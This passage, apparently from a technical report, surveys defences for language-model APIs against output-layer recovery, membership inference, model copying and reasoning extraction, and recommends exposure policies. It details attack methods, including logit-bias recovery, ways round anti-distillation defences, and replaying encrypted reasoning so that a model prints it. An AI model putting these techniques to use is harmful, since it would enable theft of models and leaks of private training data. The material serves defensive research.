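Carlini and colleagues list several ways to stop or slow the recovery of a language model's output layer:

| Measure | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Customers lose a tool for constraining output or imitating fine-tuning |
| Offer only a list of banned tokens | Stops it in the form they tested | Customers can't make a token more likely |
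| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't combine the two features |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Keeps the caller from collecting enough logits | The provider must track prompts across accounts |
| Split the output layer in two, with a non-linear step between | Removes the linear structure | The model becomes much larger |
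| Add false dimensions to the output layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Slight random changes to the output |
| Detect suspicious queries | Depends on the detector | Attackers have often evaded existing detectors |

A list of banned tokens is safe only if the API calculates logprobs before it applies the ban. Otherwise, banning a token makes the top token's logprob rise from $y$ to $y'$, and the banned token's probability is

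$$p = 1 - e^{\,y-y'}$$

Banning "garbage truck" raises BMW's probability from 0.981 to 0.999, so the probability of "garbage truck" before the ban was 1 − 0.981/0.999, or 0.018. Even without logprobs, a caller can learn the ranking by banning the top answer, seeing which token replaces it, and repeating.

The limit on queries can't depend on the model's real hidden dimension, because callers could then infer the dimension from the limit. Splitting the output layer is impractical because the new intermediate vector must be longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix alone would have over ten billion weights.

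Adding false dimensions is an easier defense. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, look like a model with 1,024 by adding weights that respond to random noise. Chen and Gong recommend subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias, which is also easy but hides only the additive constant.

### Adding noise to the logits

Noise works only if the provider adds the same noise every time a caller repeats a prompt. Otherwise, the caller can reduce the error to a tenth by averaging 100 replies. Carlini and colleagues therefore simulated noise that stayed fixed for each prompt. They write that more noise makes the output layer harder to recover but also makes the model's responses less useful.

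If the noise on each logit has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio between two probabilities is typically off by about 15%, and a token whose logit leads by 0.1 loses its lead about a quarter of the time. The same noise would hardly affect the membership test on the photograph, where the average scores are 3 apart and already vary by 1 from model to model. Noise that spoils precise measurements of the weights may therefore not protect the people in the training data at all.

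### Disguising confidences with MemGuard

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to a model's output probabilities to defend against membership inference. Many attackers train a classifier to recognise members from these probabilities. The provider trains such a classifier itself and looks for a small change to the probabilities that makes the classifier output exactly 0.5. The change must keep the same top answer, and the new values must still be probabilities that add up to one.

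The provider then applies the change to only some replies, to keep the average distortion within a budget. If the change moves the probabilities by a total of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, the provider can apply it to at most half of such replies. Customers still get the same labels, but with less accurate confidence scores.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a version of MemGuard that could change the probabilities without limit. The table gives the percentage of membership guesses that were correct, where chance is 50%.

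| Data | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping records | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Location records | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |

MemGuard never changes a label, so it cannot affect the label-only attack. The confidence attack failed completely because the attackers had tuned it on models without the defence.

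*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* tested attackers who knew about the defence. They applied MemGuard to their own shadow models and chose a separate threshold for each class. Their accuracy on location data was 69.1%, compared with 50.1% for the attacks in Jia and colleagues' evaluation. On hospital data, the best attack inferred membership from whether the model's answer was correct, and its accuracy was 74.2%. The same attack reached 68.7% on location data, so MemGuard had hidden almost all the membership information that a single reply's confidences added to its label. But the labels still revealed a good deal, and attackers can learn more from them through repeated queries.

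### Limiting what a model learns from one record

Differentially private training limits the leak at its source. In its usual form, the training program caps the influence of each example on every update and then adds random noise to the update. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models, the training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

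Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure the permitted leak, and smaller values are stricter. Put plainly, whatever an attacker observes would have been almost as likely if the person's record had not been in the data. The guarantee covers full probabilities, labels and even the published weights, because all of them depend on the record only through training. It also limits every membership test:

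$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is negligible and the attacker allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and 5.5% when it is 4. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit from this formula exceeds 100% and is no longer useful, although the attack may still fail. The protection also weakens for a secret that appears in many records, since the guarantee covers one record at a time.

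Private training greatly reduced accuracy in Choquette-Choo and colleagues' experiments, which used 2,500 images from CIFAR-10. Matching the accuracy of undefended models required an $\varepsilon$ above 100, which guarantees practically nothing. Stronger privacy settings reduced the leak, but the models then learned too little from their data. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other, non-private images and use private training only to adapt it, which reduced accuracy only slightly. These results are from 2021 and from small models, so they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a large language model would lose with private training today.

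Some other changes to training protect less than they seem to. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* retested adversarial regularisation, which trains a model both to classify well and to fool a membership classifier. On shopping data, it reduced the model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6% and the best attack's accuracy from about 67% to 59.5%. This was no better than stopping ordinary training early, which gave 76.4% and 59.2%.

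### Poisoning a competitor's copy

Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, because it limits what can be learned about any one training record, while a competitor wants the model's general behaviour. Orekondy and colleagues tested it against copying and found that it reduced the model's accuracy far more than a defence designed for the purpose.

Their own defence, *prediction poisoning*, changes the probabilities so that they push a copy's training in the wrong direction. Let $G$ be a matrix with one row per class, which gives the direction in which the copy's weights would move to make that class more probable. Training on the true probabilities $y$ moves the weights along $G^\top y$. The defence looks for false probabilities $\tilde y$ that turn this direction as far as possible:

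$$\max_{\tilde y}\left\lVert \frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\lVert G^\top\tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

The provider can't see the copy, so it calculates $G$ from a stand-in network with random weights. It finds the single class that would cause the largest turn and moves some probability to it. If that class is carrot and the budget for the total change is 0.5, the BMW photograph's probabilities become about 0.74, 0.01 and 0.25. A budget of 1 would make carrot the top answer.

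The defence reduced the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the provider's own accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the bird classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the provider's by about two points. The copies still learned something because the turn is modest, averaging about 25 degrees at reasonable settings for CIFAR-10 even when the provider knew the copy's exact weights.

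A competitor's best response is to discard the probabilities and train on the top answers. If the defence never changes the top answer, this can restore the copy's full accuracy. If the defence sometimes changes it, the copy's accuracy stays about nine points lower, but the provider also gives paying customers wrong answers. Other network designs, repeated queries and different training methods didn't help the competitor. Both versions of the defence leave honest users who need probabilities worse off.

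### Teachers trained to mislead students

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, build the deception into the model. They train a "nasty" teacher to give correct answers while making its probabilities as different as possible from those of an ordinary network:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy with the true labels} - \omega\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{nasty}\,\|\,\text{ordinary})$$

Here $\omega$ sets the weight of the second goal, and $\tau$ is the temperature for comparing the two networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 77.44% accurate on CIFAR-100, and one trained this way was 77.42% accurate. Its softened probabilities had several high peaks at wrong classes, and small students that imitated them did very badly.

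*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways around this defence. The first is to soften the nasty teacher's output with a temperature of around 50 or more, which shrinks the false peaks and makes the smaller values visible, and then mix in the correct label. The second is to train a series of models, starting with the nasty teacher, each as different as possible from the one before. Averaging their outputs partly cancels the false peaks, which differ between models, and preserves the real resemblances between classes.

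| Student on CIFAR-100 | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Nasty teacher | Nasty, high temperature | Nasty, series of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 58.38% | 62.35% | 58.62% | 61.21% | 61.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.90% | 72.75% | 3.15% | 71.01% | 71.06% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 71.43% | 74.43% | 63.67% | 74.04% | 75.23% |

The results for the series are weaker evidence of a leak, because the attacker trains new models as large as the teacher on correctly labelled data, and these models may be learning mostly from the labels. High temperature also raised ShuffleNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.41% to 74.17% without the true labels, so the nasty teacher's outputs must have contained useful information.

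*Markov Knowledge Distillation* (Yang and Ye, 2024) uses a stricter test, in which a student must outperform one trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. By this standard, nasty teachers did resist the earlier distillation methods, but they did not resist the paper's new method.

A provider could also try to remove the information instead of falsifying it. This means reducing the conditional mutual information $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, which measures how much the scores $Z$ reveal about the input $X$ to someone who already knows the answer $Y$. Training a teacher with label smoothing reduces it somewhat. If it were zero, all inputs with the same answer would get the same distribution of scores, and soft labels would reveal no more about the input than hard ones. But a blurred photograph of a BMW would then get the same scores as a sharp one, and a customer could no longer use the scores to decide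 which photographs a person should check.

### Text that is hard to learn from

Most competitors of a language-model provider train on its text, so changing the reported probabilities would not affect them. *Antidistillation sampling*, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes which tokens the teacher writes. The provider keeps a small proxy student with weights $\theta$ and finds the direction $g$ that most increases its loss on a chosen task. Each possible next token $x$ then gets a harm score:

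$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

A token has a high score if moving the proxy in the harmful direction makes that token more probable. To a first approximation, training on that token also moves the proxy in the harmful direction. The provider adds a multiple of the score to the token's logit before sampling.

This works against a student that trains on everything it receives. Research from 2026 shows that modest countermeasures weaken it:

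- **Reweighting.** *The Distillation Game* (2026) let the student give different weights to replies it had already collected. The defence was then much less effective than ordinary tests had suggested.
- **Selection.** In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), students trained on the shortest replies, after filtering out repetitive ones, reached 9.2% accuracy, compared with 5.8% without selection.
- **Further training.** *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distilled a model with half a billion parameters from poisoned replies. It started out worse than a student of clean replies, but the difference vanished after both had practised with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

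The result on further training is the most damaging for the defence, because companies that build reasoning models commonly use reinforcement learning anyway.

Newer defences change the written reasoning more visibly. One deletes ten sentences from each chain of reasoning, and the selection methods in *Hiding in Plain Sight* didn't help student models recover from it. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the reasoning. Its effect on student models solving school mathematics problems persisted after an older program paraphrased the text, but a competitor could rewrite the text more thoroughly with a modern language model. These defences also give a worse explanation to customers who read the reasoning to check an answer.

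### Stopping a disposition from spreading

The defences against copying don't address subliminal learning, because a student can acquire a disposition from outputs that look harmless and correct. The experiments on how dispositions spread tested three more direct measures:

- **Filtering.** Screening the data for suspicious content failed. Removing divergence tokens worked better, but finding them requires comparison teachers.
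- **Masking.** Excluding a word and its closest relatives from the student's loss can stop a preference for that word, but hardly affects a habit such as agreeing with false claims.
- **Changing the base model.** This usually blocks transfer through number sequences, but not through ordinary text or related words.

Someone training a student can also remove the part of each update that points towards the unwanted trait, as Kitkana and Arora did in the digit experiment. They also show why this hardly slows the intended learning. If $\phi$ is the angle between the intended update and the trait direction, then to a first approximation the student keeps a fraction $\sin^2\phi$ of its progress on each step. The average cosine of this angle was 0.0075, so the student loses only about 0.006% of its progress.

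This requires the trainer to know the trait and have examples of it, here 10,000 labelled digits, so nobody can do it for a preference they don't suspect. Liminal training doesn't need such examples and reduced transfer in small language models, but it failed in the digit experiment.

### How an evaluation goes wrong

The mistake in MemGuard's original evaluation is still common. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests defences for language models only against a naive copier and calls the results a lower bound on the defences' effectiveness. They are an upper bound, because a better attacker can only do more damage. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* recommends testing each defence against an attacker who knows it fully and adapts to it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues add a quick check. If an attack that uses confidences does worse than one that only checks whether the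 model's answer was correct, the defence has probably disrupted the first attack without removing the leak.

An attack's average accuracy can hide the risk to the people most exposed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues picked out unusual records and found that the attacks worked better on them, except when the provider had used differential privacy or very strong regularisation. Both retests of MemGuard relied mainly on average accuracy. That measure is enough to show that a defence fails, but to show that one works, an evaluator should also report results at low false-positive rates and test unusual records separately.

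Testing only one attack can also make privacy seem to improve when it has worsened. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues added shifted copies of each image to the training data, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and attacks based on confidence and on distance from the decision boundary became weaker. But an attack that queried shifted copies became stronger, and it did better than the confidence attack did on a model trained without them.

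### Defences against the four kinds of leak

The table assumes an attacker who knows the defence. "None" means that the defence doesn't act on that leak.

| Defence | Weights and behaviour | Training data | Hidden inputs | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Hinders precise recovery of weights, barely affects copying | Hides differences between very confident answers, but not from label-only attacks | Hides unlikely tokens unless logit bias is available | None if the student trains on text |
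| Top-k truncation | Little effect on copying; logit bias can restore the full vector | Little, since the target is usually in the list | Strong against single-token prompt inversion, partial for images | Weak; the top choice alone can transmit a preference |
| Chosen answer only, no logit bias | Blocks known recovery of the output layer; copying still works | Raises the number of queries | Blocks inversion from probabilities, but not from text | Weak; number sequences still transmit preferences |
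| Noise on logits | Makes recovered weights less accurate | Little at levels that keep the output useful | Probably hides faint traces | Uncertain |
| MemGuard | None by design | Fails against label-only attacks | None by design | None |
| Differentially private training | Poor protection against copying | Guaranteed limit for each record, if $\varepsilon$ is small | None | None for traits that come from many records or a prompt |
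| Prediction poisoning | Worsens copies; training on top answers undoes much or all of it | None by design | None by design | None by design |
| Nasty teachers | Adapted students overcome it | None by design | None by design | None by design |
| Antidistillation sampling | Selection, reweighting and further training weaken it | None by design | None by design | None by design |
| Filtering or masking | None | Only for material removed before training | None | Partial, and easier if the trait is known |
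| Different base model for the student | None | None | None | Good for number sequences, poor for ordinary text |
| Removing the trait from each update | None | None | None | Strong in the digit experiment, if the trait is known |

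## Deciding what an API should return

The largest providers of language models have mostly skipped these defences and stopped returning probabilities. A provider that does the same avoids many of the attacks, but takes a useful tool away from customers and auditors, and competitors can still copy its model from the text it returns.

### Practice since 2024

In March 2024, OpenAI changed its API so that reported logprobs no longer reflected the caller's logit bias. Callers could no longer use the bias to raise unlikely tokens into the list of top logprobs, which had been the cheapest way to recover the output layer. The change also disrupted harmless work. It broke the code of a researcher who was studying how well language models guess an author's gender or sexuality from an essay, and who had used the same trick to read the probabilities of labels outside the list.

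Google at first did the opposite. In July 2025, Dong announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Developers describe in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* how previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs until the API suddenly began rejecting requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision, since Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". It gave no reason and didn't cover later model families.

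OpenAI's API makes an exception for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that it rejects requests for logprobs from these models with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". They got logprobs from four models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off. All four returned the chosen token's logprob, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on three of them. A later request for 20 alternatives succeeded on GPT-5.4 and failed on its smaller version. These failures look more like bugs than policy because the API didn't refuse the requests outright.

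OpenAI's page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning effort settings from low to max, with no way to turn reasoning off, so the method that worked on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 is unavailable. The page doesn't list logprobs among the supported features, although OpenAI doesn't state there that it refuses them. The model doesn't support fine-tuning either, so outsiders can't train a student from the same base model to look for hidden traits.

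Customers who need probabilities can still use models with public weights. They can run such a model themselves or look for a host that returns logprobs.

### The case for returning only text

Callers can store the probabilities a provider sends and analyze them later with better methods. Prompt inversion, for example, improved greatly when PILS used the distributions for many tokens instead of one. A provider that tests its API against today's attacks may therefore underestimate what the same replies will reveal later.

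The argument is stronger for reasoning models, because returning a full distribution could expose their hidden reasoning, which is the text that competitors most want. The hidden reasoning comes before the answer, so it affects the answer's probabilities. In theory, a full distribution almost always identifies all the text that preceded it. How much an attacker could recover in practice is unclear, because the inversion experiments used fairly short prompts and hidden reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

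Returning only text is also easy to administer. The provider doesn't have to decide how many token probabilities to list or how many decimals to include, and as long as it doesn't offer logit bias, it doesn't have to work out which combinations of features are dangerous.

### Campaigns that collected text

US companies have disclosed campaigns to copy their models, and these campaigns sought text rather than probabilities. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate's judiciary committee, described them as prompting a model and training on its replies. Competitors would presumably go to great lengths to get probabilities if they needed them to copy a model, so these campaigns suggest that text is enough.

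Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
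| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't mention logprobs. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave DeepSeek a training signal without access to probabilities.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described similar methods in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies in September 2026. They report that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models. Some of those models, such as GPT-4o, returned logprobs, so the companies may have collected these too. But the tactics the agencies highlight are extracting written reasoning, switching to another access route when a provider blocks one, and checking replies for signs of countermeasures. Their three immediate recommendations, which also don't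 concern probabilities, are for providers to detect suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly alter replies to suspected copiers, and share information with each other.

In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how much a student model gains from training on a stronger model's full reasoning. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model on the stronger model's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One student learned from the summaries of reasoning that users can see, and the other from the full reasoning. Both then had a short phase of reinforcement learning.

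| Cybersecurity test | Tokens allowed for reasoning | Score with summaries | Score with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student that learned from full reasoning did better when it could reason at length, but worse on ExploitBench when it had to be brief. Both students learned from text, so the experiment doesn't measure how much logprobs would add. A provider could measure that with the same design, by training one student on replies alone and another on replies with logprobs.

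Text can also reveal what a provider thinks it has hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes how attackers obtained encrypted reasoning without breaking the encryption. They copied it from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in readable form. On two days in July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, an average of fewer than four each.

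Both companies have since made their models' reasoning harder to extract. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against the original safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra. The models themselves also differ, so the safeguards may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data that copiers harvest by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the reduction Anthropic reports to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning.

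Some of these measures also burden honest developers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's new models discard their later reasoning if a program edits an earlier part of the conversation, for example to shorten it. The model then has to reason again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean several hundred per million, and it charges for blocked requests.

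Logprobs would probably make some copying more efficient, but the disclosed campaigns show that withholding them doesn't prevent it. There is a stronger case for withholding logprobs to protect a hidden prompt, the output layer or a training record, because they make attacks on those possible or easier.

### What customers lose

To catch ambiguous classifications, Dong has a program compare the top two logprobs and send the case to a person if they are too close. If a model gives "Positive" 48% and "Negative" 45%, the logprobs differ by only 0.06. In Dong's restaurant example, the gap between "Neutral" and "Positive" is 4.80, so the program can accept the answer. Accepting every answer above a fixed probability, such as 90%, is safe only if the customer has confirmed on labelled cases that answers assigned a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

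Dong also uses logprobs to judge whether an answer rests on the documents a search system supplied. In a demonstration with a fictional knowledge base, the average logprob of the answer was highest when the search had found the right material. But a high average only means that the wording was predictable, and a model that repeats an error from a document can score just as well. In free text, several wordings of the same answer also share its probability, so each may have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Logprobs are therefore most useful when the answer comes from a fixed list of short options.

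Developers on OpenAI's forum want logprobs so they can measure a model's confidence. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one uses them as a cheap measure of confidence in classification labels, but gets an empty list when the API has to reply in a fixed format. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another asks for any other way to score confidence. An older model without reasoning may be enough for such work. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that requesting 20 alternative tokens works on GPT-4.1 nano.

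If an API doesn't return logprobs, a customer can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer comes back. If the true probability is 90%, an estimate from 100 replies will typically be off by about three percentage points. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 100 replies of 500 tokens each cost $2.50, while a single reply costs 2.5 cents. A lender could afford that for a loan application, but sorting a million emails this way would cost $2.5 million.

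The loss is probably smaller with a reasoning model. Its reasoning has often determined the answer before it starts writing it, so the answer may get a probability near 1 even if another attempt would have led to a different conclusion. Unlike a single logprob, repeating the whole process takes that uncertainty into account.

### What auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send questions and read replies can find failures, but has trouble explaining them or ruling out others. It recommends giving auditors information about how the developer built the model, as well as access to weights, internal activations and gradients, which allow stronger attacks and direct study of how the model works. Logits give an auditor much less. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions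 logits, activations and gradients as kinds of access that a model's evaluators may need.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can test whether a lending model treats applicants differently by race without seeing any scores, by changing only the details that indicate race and comparing the decisions. Seeing the probabilities would make the test more sensitive, because they can shift slightly without changing a decision. To confirm which model produced a disputed reply, an auditor needs more logprobs than the model has hidden dimensions, and the parameters of its last layer. If the auditor is looking for a behavior that appears only under certain conditions, permission to fine-tune a copy of the model may help more than any number of logits.

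Special access can also attract impostors. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. A provider that offers logits to researchers should therefore expect some applicants to be competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns about the dangers of unauthorised copying, but is also meant to avoid discouraging legitimate uses.

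The US agencies' advice to alter replies for suspected copiers could also distort audits. Auditors, like copiers, send many unusual and repetitive prompts. If a provider mistakes an auditor for a copier, the auditor will measure altered replies instead of the ones ordinary users get. Providers that alter replies should exempt registered auditors, and auditors should repeat some questions from an ordinary account to check that the answers are comparable.

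### A procedure for choosing the exposure level

**1. List what needs protection, and from whom.** For each kind of reply, the provider should note who supplied each part of the input. The provider's instructions, another customer's documents and the model's hidden reasoning must be kept secret from the person who reads the reply. The provider should also list the people who can read stored scores.

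**2. Find the effective exposure level.** Many APIs let callers restrict the answer to a list of options. This can expose the relative probabilities of unlikely answers if the server excludes all other tokens before it samples. Suppose a caller first allows only BMW and garbage truck, then only garbage truck and carrot. Counting the replies gives two ratios, and multiplying them gives the ratio of BMW to carrot. Estimating this ratio to within 10% would take about 16,000 replies, compared with about 112,000 from unrestricted sampling at the same temperature.

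**3. The provider should run the attacks.** It should test each asset separately, using attackers who know the defences, and include the text-only attack that needs the fewest resources.

**4. Price the marginal leak.** Let $s(B)$ be an attacker's success rate with a budget of $B$. The marginal leak is what the scores add to it:

$$\Delta(B) = s_{\text{text and scores}}(B) - s_{\text{text}}(B)$$

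The benefit of scores to an attacker varies greatly. In Orekondy and colleagues' copying experiments, it was tiny for a ten-class classifier and large for a 200-class one. The provider should repeat the comparison of attacks with and without scores at several budgets, since the ranking can reverse, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. If the text-only attack already succeeds almost every time, withholding scores mainly hurts customers.

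**5. Set access tiers.** Customers who need more than text rarely need the whole distribution. A reasonable starting point is:

| Tier | What replies contain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Text | No logit bias |
| Verified customer | Relative probabilities of registered labels | No secret instructions in the input |
| Auditor | Full logits, and weights if the audit requires them | A contract and an environment that the provider controls |

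The verified customer should register the labels in advance. If callers could submit a new list of 20 labels with each request, they could keep one label the same, change the other 19, and get the full distribution over 100,000 tokens after about 5,300 requests. With one permanent list of 20, the scores can vary in at most 19 independent directions however many prompts the caller sends, so the caller can't learn from them that the model has, say, 4,096 hidden dimensions.

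**6. Limiting total use as well as speed.** OpenAI's standard limits for GPT-6 Astra are 5,000 to 15,000 requests a minute. If an API with the lower limit accepted logit bias and returned only the most probable token, a caller could make the 370,000 queries needed for one full distribution in 74 minutes. Someone with 24,000 accounts would need about 15 queries from each. To be useful, a limit has to apply to the total number of similar prompts across related accounts, even though tracking them reduces privacy.

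**7. The provider should retest after every change.** A new model, a server software update or a new output format can change the effective level. Outsiders noticed when GPT-5.4 began to return 20 alternatives after a period of errors, and a provider should catch such changes before outsiders do. An automatic test can request every combination of features each day and flag any reply that contains more than the policy allows. If the provider decides to return less, it should announce when the change will happen, because some customers' safety checks will depend on the scores.

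### Four cases

The provider of a public chatbot needs to protect the system prompt, the hidden reasoning and the model's general abilities. Users have little use for logprobs, so the provider should return only text and not let them set logit bias. It should still assume that persistent users will work out roughly what the system prompt contains, and keep passwords and customer data out of it. The measures worth taking against copying are protecting the reasoning and detecting groups of related accounts. Businesses that want to classify texts can use a separate service that has no secret prompt and returns the probabilities of the labels they have registered.

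Suppose a company sells hospitals a model for finding tumours in scans. The hospital supplies each scan, so the scores don't reveal anyone else's input to it. The privacy risk is to the patients whose scans were used to train the model. But doctors need to know when the model is unsure, so returning only a diagnosis could do real harm.

A good compromise is to report confidence in broad bands, with everything above 95% in the top band. Take the earlier example of a record whose scores average 6 in models that trained on it and 3 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A confidence of 95% corresponds to a score of 2.94, so the record falls in the top band for 99.9% of the models that trained on it and 52% of the others. A top-band reply is therefore less than twice as likely if the record was in the training data. If the interface instead rounds confidence to two decimals, a reply of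 1.00 is about 70 times as likely for a model that trained on the record.

An attacker can search for the edge between two bands as another boundary, as in the label-only attacks. A hospital has no reason to submit thousands of slightly altered copies of one scan, so the company can strictly limit submissions of similar images. It should also consider differentially private training, and test whether the bands match the actual error rates among each hospital's patients. If doctors need to distinguish 96% from 99.9%, the company can add a band and rerun the membership test.

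Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can compute its full output distributions, and no API policy will protect the weights or the training data. The developer has to test for memorised records and unwanted dispositions before release, since it can't recall the copies afterwards.

A company that hosts a model with published weights has good reason to return logprobs when customers write their own prompts, because customers can use them to check that it is serving the advertised model. If the company adds a secret system prompt, however, an attacker who has the weights can guess the prompt, compute the logprobs it would produce and compare them with the API's reply. If the host runs the published model unaltered, even a short list of logprobs can confirm a correct guess. The host should therefore return fewer logprobs for a product with a secret prompt than for the same model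 without one.

Suppose a regulator hires an outside firm to audit a proprietary model. Full logits let the firm measure small effects without having to recover the logits through repeated queries, but they also let it extract the model's output layer. For a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, full distributions for 5,000 prompts fit into a two-gigabyte file, which is enough to reconstruct the layer up to a change of basis. To limit this risk, the provider can have the auditor work on the provider's machines and take away only results that both sides have agreed on.

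The contract should also protect the auditor. A provider could supply a safer model for the audit than the one it sells, so the contract should let the auditor compare the two with text-only tests from accounts the provider doesn't know about. It should also guarantee access to new versions, because an audit of one version may no longer hold after more training.
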